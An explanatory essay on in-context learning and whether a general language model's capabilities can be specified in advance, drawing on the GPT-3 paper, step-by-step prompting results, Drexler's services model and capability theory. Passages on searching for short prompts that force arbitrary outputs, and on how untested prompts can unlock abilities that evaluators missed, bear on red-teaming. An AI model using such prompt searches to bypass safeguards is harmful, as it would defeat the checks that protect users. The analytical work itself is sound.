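# In-context learning and whether a general AI model's capabilities can be specified

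## What are a general-purpose model, in-context learning and a capability specification?

A general-purpose language model is a computer program trained on a broad body of text and used for many tasks, from translating letters to writing software. Users give it a task as text. In-context learning happens when that text, which may include an instruction, worked examples or a manual, improves the model's performance on the task without changing the trained model. A capability specification is a statement, made before a system is used, of what it can and cannot do. Engineers write them for pumps, aircraft and payroll software. People disagree about whether anyone can write one for a general-purpose model, because users can keep giving it new tasks after its release.

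### The parts of a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Its predecessor, GPT-3, treated the number 940 as one token but split 941 into two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this quirk explains much of why such models could struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again, building the answer one token at a time. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside it that determine the result of the computation. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

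Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers give the model text from encyclopedias, books, academic articles, websites and computer code, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights for a chosen task or style. Today developers use it mainly to make models follow instructions.

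After training, a user who cannot change a model's weights can still change the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Besides the user's question, the prompt may include examples, documents, earlier parts of a conversation and hidden instructions from the company that runs the service. The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, a few pages of English, but windows that hold whole books have since become common. The weights do not change when a model picks up information from a prompt, so that information is gone at the next call unless someone puts it into the new prompt, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

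A program called a scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness) often does this instead of a person. It builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools such as a web browser and keeps track of what has happened so far. It then calls the model again, in a loop that needs no human steering. The scaffold can thus carry information between calls that the model alone would lose.

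A model can also add to its own context while it answers. In a chain of thought, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. van Duijn and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics word problems, on which GPT-3 at first got only around 15% right. GPT-3 was answering at once, where a pupil would have worked through the problem in stages. Researchers found in 2022 that showing the model a few examples with the working included led to much better reasoning, and that even placing the words "Let's think step by step" just before the answer helped. Neither method changed the model's weights. A tester who concluded in 2021 that GPT-3 could not do school mathematics would therefore have been describing a way of prompting the model as much as the model itself.

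### In-context learning

The term goes back to the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. At the time, the usual way to get good performance on a language task was to fine-tune a pretrained model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that one task, and then to do the same again for the next task. People need much less: a short instruction, or a couple of examples, will often do. The GPT-3 team wanted to see how far a model could get on the same terms. Their method was to use the prompt "as a form of task specification", with an instruction, a few demonstrations or both, and to let the model complete the next case by predicting what text comes next. A prompt of this kind with three examples and a query looks like this:

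```
bread -> pain
snow -> neige
key -> clé
bridge ->
```

A model that continues with "pont" has done the task, although nobody mentioned French or translation. Brown and colleagues called a prompt with several examples "few-shot". It usually had between 10 and 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window. A "one-shot" prompt has one example, and a "zero-shot" prompt has only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French". The weights stay fixed in all three settings, unlike in fine-tuning.

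The paper describes this as two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining on a huge variety of text changes the model's weights and gives it a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which runs within one sequence of text, the model uses those skills to adapt to whatever task the sequence contains. The paper calls the inner loop "in-context learning".

An earlier attempt with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-3 did far better. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score equalled or beat those of the best fine-tuned models that, like GPT-3, had to answer without looking anything up. The team also trained smaller versions, from 125 million parameters upwards. Across 42 benchmarks, scores rose faster with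 model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't, which suggested that larger models make better use of the examples. However, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Current models are far stronger, but researchers still use the experiment's method and vocabulary.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt, as their paper's title suggests, or recognised tasks it had already learned in pretraining. They expected the answer to vary by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since no one can learn French from three word pairs, and the examples in the prompt only show that French is wanted. Unscrambling the letters of a word, or using an invented word after seeing one definition of it, seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt. Task recognition is the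 use of a prompt to identify a task the model already knew, and task learning is the use of a prompt to acquire a rule it did not have. Either can produce a good score. The difference matters for specification because, if a model only recognises tasks, the set of tasks it can do was fixed when training ended, even if nobody has a list of them.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) limits it to learning from a few demonstrations and cites the GPT-3 paper for this definition. *Nested Learning* (2025) cites the same paper for a wider definition, a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, and criticizes later theory for narrowing it. The GPT-3 paper's 2020 wording fits the wider definition better because it allowed for instructions as well as examples.

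Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for the wide usage in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They count any sequence task in which the best possible predictor does better, on average, when it sees the earlier part of the sequence than when it sees only the current item and its position. This includes learning from examples, but also following instructions and using explanations attached to the examples. It includes role prompts too: introducing an answer as the work of a masterful French translator gave better translations than a simple few-shot prompt did. It also covers models' ability to continue a series of numbers that combines a trend with a seasonal swing, where there is no clear division into questions and answers. The most basic case is using a nearby "river" to settle which kind of "bank" a sentence is about.

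Lampinen and colleagues defend this broad definition by arguing that a model has learned something by any reasonable standard if it meets a truly new definition in a prompt and then uses it to answer questions correctly. They argue that simpler cases differ from this one only in degree, though they admit that including them may seem to make the word "learning" meaningless. They do not claim that a model that handles the simple cases can also handle the impressive ones. For example, a model may distinguish the two senses of "bank" but be unable to pick up an unfamiliar task.

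The wide sense also includes feedback. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026), a language model attempts a task with the current context in its prompt, and a reward function scores the attempt or returns a written diagnosis of the error. An optimizer, also built on a language model, reads the record and revises the context for the next attempt. The cycle resembles training, except that the corrections change the context instead of the model's weights.

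The wide sense of in-context learning is more useful for specifying capabilities, because a customer who pastes a 300-page manual into the prompt may change what the model can do at least as much as one who supplies three examples. In-context learning here therefore means doing a task better because of any kind of information in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

### What a specification is for

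The prompt above specifies a task, and the user writes it at the moment of use. Engineers usually use "specification" to mean a description of the system that its supplier settles beforehand. SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, describes a set of measurable requirements that state, from the supplier's side, what characteristics, functions and performance a system is to possess. The requirements need to be measurable because a requirement that no test could show to be unmet would be useless to a customer. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), includes the use of requirements in verification, which checks a product against what its supplier undertook to build, and in validation, which checks that it serves the people who need it. The standard applies to both products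 and services throughout their life, so a specification has to be updated as the system changes.

Suppose a company sells a service that translates English business letters into French. The company might specify that the service handles letters of up to 2,000 words, returns each within ten seconds, and makes no more than one serious error in fifty letters, as judged by professional translators. A law firm considering the service can use this specification to decide what to rely on and where it will still need a human translator. A tester knows to draw a sample of letters, time the replies, and have translators count the errors. A safety reviewer can use the specification to rule out risks. If the service can only turn an English letter into a French one, the reviewer need not ask whether it might give someone instructions for breaking into a computer network.

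A buyer and a tester want a floor, a level of performance below which the service will not fall, and most requirements state floors. The reviewer needs more from the document, because ruling something out takes a ceiling, a limit on what the system can do. For most machines, the ceiling hardly needs writing down because it follows from how they are built. No one needs to test a pump for unrelated abilities, for example. The GPT-3 team saw that their model was different. They wrote that malicious uses were hard to foresee because they often involve repurposing a model for ends, or in settings, that its makers never intended. If a new prompt can bring out an ability that nobody has listed, a reviewer cannot treat the list as a ceiling.

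*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, offers an influential picture of advanced AI in which both the least and the most a system can do could still be specified. It argues that very broad ability need not reside in any single system. Drexler's basic unit is the service, a task performed for a person or another program. Services draw on narrower services, as modern software does, and each component is defined by its function and how it is called. Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended capacity to develop new services on demand, which a coordinated pool of development services can supply. His model case is translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only turn one text into another, after which the task is over. Tasks need not be formally defined, in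 Drexler's view, but they must be bounded. He also separates learning from competence, since learning can take place during development, using data from many copies of a system, while each released version is a fixed piece of software. He expects stable products with a specific purpose to be suited to extensive testing before release.

GPT-3 appeared the following year. Its weights were also fixed on release, but users could give it tasks for which nobody had developed a service. Can anyone state in advance what such a model can and cannot do, when this depends in part on prompts that no one has written yet? If a complete list isn't possible, can measurements still bound what those prompts could get the model to do?

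## Why would learning from the prompt defeat a list of capabilities?

The obvious way to specify what a system can do is to list its tasks, with a level of performance for each. The services in Drexler's picture suit such a list, because each one has a bounded task of its own. The case against writing one for a general-purpose model runs as follows:

1. What a model does depends on its weights and its prompt together.
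2. The supplier fixes the weights before release, but users write most of the prompts afterwards.
3. With some of those prompts, the model will do tasks that nobody foresaw at release.
4. A list written at release contains only tasks that somebody foresaw.
5. So a list written at release is incomplete.

Hardly anyone disputes the premises about weights and prompts, which only describe how the software works. People disagree about whether there are many unforeseen tasks and whether those tasks matter.

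An incomplete list can still give a buyer a minimum level of performance for the tasks on it, though it can't give a safety reviewer an upper limit on what the model can do. The argument also doesn't rule out other kinds of specification. A supplier could state a rule that covers many tasks at once, or a limit on one particular task, such as "no prompt shorter than 10,000 words will get the model to do this".

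### What "cannot be listed" can mean

People who say that nobody can list a model's capabilities may mean that it can do infinitely many tasks, that no short rule describes those tasks, that nobody knows them all at release, or that they change with what users supply. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

An infinite number of possible tasks doesn't by itself make a system's capabilities impossible to specify. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can add 10<sup>16</sup> different pairs of whole numbers, far too many to print in a manual. If its display had no limit, there would be infinitely many. But the manual needs only one sentence: "Enter two whole numbers, and the display will show their sum." That sentence covers sums nobody has ever entered, and anyone who can add can check the calculator against it. A tester doesn't have to try every sum,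 because the same circuit does them all.

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window can receive only a finite number of different prompts. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, so the number of possible prompts has more than 9,600 digits. For each prompt, the weights determine the probability of every possible next token. A complete table of GPT-3's responses was therefore fixed when the model was released, although nobody could ever write it out.

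The calculator has a short rule, and nobody has found one for a language model. The weights are a rule of a sort, since running them gives the model's answer, but a buyer can't read through 175 billion numbers and learn how the model will do on a new task. A useful rule would be something like "this model can do any task of this type, up to this size". *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports that accuracy varied between formally similar tasks, which is a reason to doubt that a simple rule of that form will work. If two tasks have nearly the same structure and the model does well on only one of them, a description of the structure is not enough to predict performance. De Wynter takes the same finding as a sign that in-context learning generalises poorly as an all-purpose method. So a model can be hard to describe because its abilities are patchy, not necessarily because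 they are vast.

Whether anyone knows all the tasks a model can do at release depends on how hard people have looked. Doctors sometimes discover a new use for a drug years after its approval, although the molecule hasn't changed. A model's unlisted abilities may likewise be present at release but undiscovered. If so, more testing will make the list more complete, even if it never covers everything.

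The claim that capabilities change with what users supply needs refining, because a calculator's output also changes with its input, and the rule for addition already allows for that. A programmable calculator is a closer comparison, because its owner can enter a program for mortgage payments that its maker never thought of. The maker specifies the instructions and the memory, and leaves the programs to the owner. With a language model, a manual or a set of examples in the prompt works like the program, but nobody has a table of instructions for working out what a given prompt will do. The argument against lists is strongest when it combines two points: users supply material that the supplier has never seen, and nobody knows a rule for predicting what the model will be able to do with it.

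### A sentence that changed the scores

The step-by-step prompt is a real case of users learning more about a released model than they would have from a list of its capabilities. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, worked mainly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They accessed it through OpenAI's API in April and May 2022, so they varied the prompt without changing the model.

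Their method used two prompts. The first was a question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model responded by writing out some reasoning. The second was the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and they took the first number in the reply as the answer. For comparison, they asked the same questions without the reasoning stage. They tested this on twelve sets of problems, including GSM8K and MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic word problems.

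| Prompt given to text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with the working shown | 93.0% | 48.7% |

One sentence with no arithmetic in it improved performance far more than eight solved problems did. It also helped PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, raising its MultiArith score from 25.5% to 66.1% and its GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%. The largest relative gain came on a task that sounds trivial, joining the last letters of four names, where OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 0.2% to 57.6%.

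The exact wording mattered in ways that would have been hard to guess. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, 21 points below the full sentence. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score for the question alone. The full sentence did little for small models or for single-step arithmetic problems, and it lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

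Such tests partly measure whether the model gives its answer in the expected form. On questions about whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone, the plain prompt scored 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another. Step-by-step reasoning scored 87.8% with the second phrase, which is still a large gain but much smaller than the gain over 12.8%. On MultiArith, the same change of closing phrase moved the plain prompt's score by only five points, so formatting can't explain the main result.

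The case only partly supports the argument against lists. Researchers already had benchmarks for school arithmetic, so any sensible list would have included it, though with a score that was far too low. The list's writers might have missed the prompt that raised the score. Since the prompt teaches no arithmetic, the ability must have come from training, and Kojima and colleagues themselves write of knowledge "hidden inside" the models. Their result is good evidence that a supplier may not know at release what a model can do, but it is not evidence that users can give a model abilities it lacked.

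A more thorough search might also have found the prompt earlier. Kojima and colleagues credit Reynolds and McDonell with showing in 2021 that "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" helped with a simple arithmetic problem, though without measuring the effect across tasks. When Kojima and colleagues tested that prompt on MultiArith, the model scored 72.2%. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning unasked, which removes this particular gap, but testers still don't know which other untried prompts would improve results.

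### Learning and competence

Drexler's distinction between learning and competence answers the objection that a system that learns cannot be specified. People confuse the two, he argues, because humans combine them. We call children intelligent because they learn well, and experts intelligent because of what they can do. If a drug or a neurological defect stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, the expert might still solve hard problems brilliantly, and we would still consider the expert intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses rewards to shape a system's behaviour during training, but the trained system can then do its job without receiving any.

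Drexler concludes from this that a fixed release avoids two control problems. If competence always came with learning, every capable system would keep changing and might become unstable. Its states could also grow complicated, and its developers might understand them poorly.

In-context learning is literally consistent with this account, since the weights stay fixed, but it casts doubt on the conclusion because a model with fixed weights no longer has a fixed set of tasks it can do. Similarly, the expert with no long-term memory could read the manual for an unfamiliar machine in the morning and, with the manual open on the desk, repair the machine in the afternoon. An examiner who had tested the expert the day before, without the manual, would have misjudged what the expert could do, even though the expert forgets everything overnight.

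Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made an early form of this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), more than a year before GPT-3. He observed that people reuse most of the same mental faculties from task to task. If many AI services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. He added that meta-learning, which means training a system to be good at learning new tasks, "doesn't fit naturally" into the services model. The two loops in the GPT-3 paper, an outer loop of slow training and an inner loop of quick adaptation within a prompt, closely match that description of meta-learning.

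Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, later generalised the point by distinguishing systems that do well at many tasks because developers have optimised them for each one from systems that can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training. A list suits the first kind because developers have a record of what they optimised for, but they have no such record for the new tasks that the second kind can understand.

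Drexler's report does allow for open-ended ability, in the services that develop other services. These services can develop a new capability without changing themselves. This works well as long as development and use are separate steps, because someone can inspect the new service before it is used. When a user pastes a manual into a prompt, the same model learns the new task and performs it seconds later, and nobody has tested the model with that manual.

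*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that evaluators still gain a great deal from testing a fixed model. Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, so users get the same model that the evaluators tested. The essay contrasts this with continual learning, in which a model's weights would keep changing as it served users, and which had not yet reached frontier models in January 2026. Its example is a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then, over six months of talking to security researchers, learns more about how to exploit software flaws. The original evaluation would then no longer describe the model in use. Memory features and retrieved documents are different, the essay points out, because they add to the context and leave the weights unchanged. The owner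 of a harmful document can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Freezing a model's weights has real advantages. An evaluator can repeat a test with the same prompt, and what one user puts into a prompt doesn't leak into the weights that serve everyone else. But an evaluation of a frozen model can become misleading before the next update, contrary to the essay's claim that it remains valid until then. The step-by-step prompt made an earlier finding that text-davinci-002 "cannot solve these problems" misleading without any change to the model's weights. Likewise, a frozen coding assistant could receive the security researchers' material in its prompt and might make some use of it. An evaluation stays valid for the prompts it covered and for any others that affect the model in the same way, but it takes evidence to determine which others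 do.

Drexler still separates training from deployment in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay that looks back over two years of writing on AI. The essay describes the pattern as "train, then deploy" and calls a frozen model stable because it performs without modifying itself. That is correct about the model's weights, but it doesn't show how much the model's performance varies with the prompt, which a buyer or reviewer also needs to know.

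### One model, many services

The success of language models raised a more basic question about the services picture, namely why anyone would build separate systems at all. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that Drexler's report had neglected foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses. Barnett took the report to suggest, perhaps against Drexler's intention, that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, as cheaply as they could. This makes sense while training is cheap, but it becomes very wasteful once good performance takes an enormous amount of computing, because most of what each model has to learn is the same.

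Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so automating ten costs $10 trillion. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost only $1.009 trillion. In the first case, companies would automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable, while in the second they could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

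He still saw a use for specialised systems. General models cost more to run, so a company that needs only translation has a reason to fine-tune a model for translation and then shrink it. Running a company may require much broader abilities, which could make a general model worth its cost. He also thought that most systems would be derived from a few shared models, so a flaw in one of those could appear in products across the economy. He thought the services model needed updating, but that its core might still be right.

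Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and partly conceded this point. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also accepted that they weakened, though not decisively, his argument that putting such broad abilities into one system would be needlessly complex. But he argued that generality makes specialisation easier. A developer can fit a capable general model to a narrow role by fine-tuning it or simply by writing a prompt, and the result may be cheaper and more reliable than the general model. On this view the services model still holds, with services as roles that one underlying model can fill.

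The two positions are closer than they first appear, and neither settles whether anyone can list a model's capabilities. Barnett's argument is mainly about cost, and the adaptation he had in mind was fine-tuning, which produces a new version that someone can test before release. Prompting, by contrast, makes adaptation almost free and lets users do it themselves. Drexler's reply explains how a supplier can promise good translation from a service built on a general model, but it doesn't show that the service can only translate. A prompt that assigns a role leaves the model's other abilities in the weights, and whether they can be used depends on how the service is built. Drexler's own review acknowledged how much depends on the prompt, noting that language models could take on the role of a system with bounded goals or one that proposes plans for world conquest.

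### How much can users add?

Some sceptics accept that users write the prompts but think that prompts change a model too little to matter. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a newsletter essay, quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that rewriting a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, produces nothing close to the improvement a human employee makes on the job. People build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise. The essay argues that memory and similar additions can teach a model some of a user's preferences, but agrees that they don't bring radical changes.

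Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, supports this view by pointing out that AI companies put great effort into training particular skills into their models before release. That would be an odd use of money if the models could soon learn those skills on the job. He considers the reply that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he says most jobs also need skills specific to one company, and he saw no robust and efficient way for models to acquire those.

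If Patel is right, a supplier's list may come close to covering what customers will find valuable, because the supplier trained the model for most of it. But comparing a model with an employee sets a high standard. A model could improve far less than a person does over six months and still use a pasted manual to do a task nobody had thought to test. An employer could reasonably ignore that ability if it was unreliable, but a safety reviewer couldn't if the task was dangerous and a user could try it many times.

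## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt more than quadrupled text-davinci-002's score on the MultiArith word problems. Most people who test language models would say the model could already solve such problems before anyone tried that sentence, because the model itself had not changed. This depends on how ability is defined, and other definitions give different answers.

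### Some prompt that works

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, state the definition they think machine learning researchers use in practice, which they call the orthodox analysis. By this definition, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. By "the model" they mean only the weights and the network's design. The background conditions are everything else that affects the answer, including how the software splits text into tokens, how it picks each next token, and above all the prompt. A task consists of many queries, such as pairs of two-digit numbers to add, and a prompting strategy turns each query into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?".

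The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of correctly answering any given question, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. A single failure is also weak evidence that a model can't do something. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why a model may fail one test item: unstable generation, ambiguous wording, or marking software that misreads the answer.

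The other half of the definition, "some set of background conditions", fits how researchers treat repeated failure. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but we don't conclude that the expert has lost the ability. Cognitive scientists call this the difference between competence and performance. For a language model, the equivalent of bad lighting is often a bad prompt, but it can also be the way the software splits text into tokens. On one set of abstract puzzles, models did much better when researchers changed how the text was split.

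Under the orthodox definition, a model has an ability if even one prompt elicits it, no matter how many others fail. This suits a safety reviewer, who worries about the best prompt that any user might find. Average performance is more useful to a buyer whose staff will type ordinary requests. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as performance that stays well above a baseline when averaged over a range of queries and prompts, and that small changes of wording don't destroy. On this definition, whether text-davinci-002 could do MultiArith depends on how many of the prompts in the average ask for step-by-step reasoning.

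### Right answers for the wrong reason

Harding and Sharadin object that the orthodox definition counts coincidences as capabilities. One of their examples is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows the instruction gives the correct sum without adding the numbers. In another, the prompt tells the model to answer any question with a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to pick 57.

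These examples alone don't refute the orthodox definition. A model told to output 57 gets nearly all other sums wrong, so it isn't reliable. Harding and Sharadin's cases from real tests are a stronger objection. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on benchmarks for judging whether a conclusion follows from premises. McCoy and colleagues showed that much of this success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset of causes and effects. Both models did reliably well on a benchmark, but their scores were poor evidence of the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

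Harding and Sharadin's remedy adapts an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. For short, they describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

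They also offer a two-part test of whether an output is directed at a task. Changes to the input that matter for the task should change the output, and changes that don't matter should leave it the same. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 matters, and replacing "+" with "plus" doesn't. A model that follows its instructions should behave like this:

| Prompt | First output | After 23 becomes 24 | After "+" becomes "plus" |
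|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| The same, after an instruction to output 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| The same, after an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | any number from 50 to 60 | any number from 50 to 60 |

Only the plain question passes both parts of the test. If the model is told to output 57, its answer stays the same when it should change, and if it is told to pick at random, its answer will probably change when it should stay the same. An evaluator can also test the rival explanation directly by changing the 57 in the instruction to another number and checking whether the model outputs that number.

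An output can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose a model gives 56 as the answer to an addition problem that includes 23, and 56 is incorrect. If the answer changes to 57 when 23 becomes 24, and stays at 56 when only the wording changes, the model is apparently adding, but badly. Such errors count against its ability. Refusals and random numbers don't, because the evaluator discards every output that fails the test and calculates the success rate on the rest. If few outputs remain, the evidence is weak.

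A prompt can raise a model's score by getting it to attempt the intended task or by making it more likely to succeed when it does. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples help partly in the first way, and a chain of thought in the second. Their account of examples fits task recognition well, but in task learning the examples would also have to raise the success rate, because they supply a rule that the model lacked.

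The test can't distinguish between two processes that always produce the same behaviour, and Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the text matters, so testers have no irrelevant changes to use in the second part of the test. It is also unclear how far a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping.

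The hardest case is a model that developers have trained to refuse so reliably that no prompt will ever make it produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the conditional analysis implies that it has an ability nobody can use. Harding and Sharadin think most people would say that the training had removed the ability. They mention that the analysis might be repaired by requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result. That requirement matters most to a safety reviewer, who needs to know whether any prompt will make the model produce hate speech.

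### Reachable sets

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, has a term for what some input can bring about. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. They start with a piece of text, x, and allow a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt can make the model produce. Researchers can rarely map the whole set, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical measure. Given a collection of texts paired with wanted outputs y, a model is k-ε controllable if the wanted output is out of reach in at most a fraction ε of cases:

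Pr(y is not in the reachable set of x for prompts of up to k tokens) ≤ ε

They tested this on three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, with fragments of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. For each fragment, they chose a token and searched for a prompt that would make it the model's most likely next token. The search began with one-token prompts and stopped at ten tokens.

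The search succeeded over 97% of the time for all three models when the target was the token that really came next in the article. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was among the 75 tokens the model considered most likely. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, it succeeded 46% of the time for Falcon-7b. So with k = 10, the measured ε for Falcon-7b was about 0.03 for real continuations and 0.54 for arbitrary ones. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These percentages are minimums, since a better search might have found prompts that this one missed.

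The models are old and far weaker than current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of what prompts can do today. Being able to output a given token is also a much weaker property than having a skill. Bhargava and colleagues ran a separate search for each fragment and gave the search algorithm the target token. Someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra might find ten tokens that make a model output "Canberra", even if the model can't otherwise answer geography questions. A model has a skill only if a single prompting strategy works across many queries, including ones whose answers the strategy's author doesn't know.

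What a model can reach also depends on how probable an output must be to count as reachable. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability". By that standard, the program that picks tokens at random can reach everything too. Soatto and colleagues therefore turned to a stricter notion that requires near certainty. Their analysis doesn't cover chain of thought or in-context learning.

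In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) moved from single tokens to properties of whole answers. In one experiment, they asked three small models from 2025 for stories with a given degree of formality, from 0 to 1, and after each attempt told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. With instructions alone, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Results differed on other tasks. For example, Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing a string of a requested length.

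Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many samples a tester needs. If there are N possible outcomes, the tester should draw at least log(δ/N)/log(1 − p) prompts at random, and never fewer than N. With probability 1 − δ, the sample will then include every outcome that such prompts produce at least a fraction p of the time. For two outcomes, safe and unsafe, with p at 1% and δ at 5%, this comes to 368 prompts. The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts the tester drew from. An attacker who searches for a rare prompt isn't drawing at random, and an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 draws probably wouldn't appear in a sample that size.

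### Counting the prompts

Short prompts cannot specify every possible task, because there are more tasks than short prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 (10<sup>5</sup>) tokens has 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token prompts. But even if the only tasks are rules that answer yes or no to each string of ten bits, there are far more tasks than that. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 such strings, and a rule can give either answer to each, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> rules, or about 10<sup>308</sup>.

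If the software always picks the most likely token, each prompt makes the model follow at most one of these rules. Prompts of 20 tokens can therefore select at most 10<sup>100</sup> of the 10<sup>308</sup> rules, fewer than one in 10<sup>207</sup>. Giving every rule its own prompt would require prompts of at least 62 tokens, because 61 tokens give only 10<sup>305</sup> combinations and 62 give 10<sup>310</sup>. Even then, a real model might not follow a different rule for each prompt.

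Better training can change which rules the short prompts select, but not how many rules they can select. A longer chain of thought doesn't help either, because it adds computation without adding prompts. A tool could fetch a document that states the missing rule, but the document would then be part of the prompt and count toward its length. The limit is compatible with theorems on computational universality because those theorems let prompts be as long as necessary. For example, *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one specially built model can compute any computable function from a suitable prompt.

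Nearly all of the 10<sup>308</sup> rules are patternless lists of yes and no that nobody would want. A useful rule, such as "answer yes if the number of ones is even", often fits in a dozen tokens. The number of rules that prompts can specify also grows quickly with prompt length. By the same arithmetic, there are enough prompts of a million tokens to specify every yes-or-no rule on 23 bits, though not on 24. The counting argument therefore refutes the claim that a short prompt can make a model do anything at all, but it doesn't rule out any particular task that people care about.

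*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, there are fewer prompts than possible answers, so no prompt can produce some of the answers. The paper also shows that, for any given transformer, if the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives nearly the same response to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. The theorem doesn't give the prompt length at which this would happen in a commercial model.

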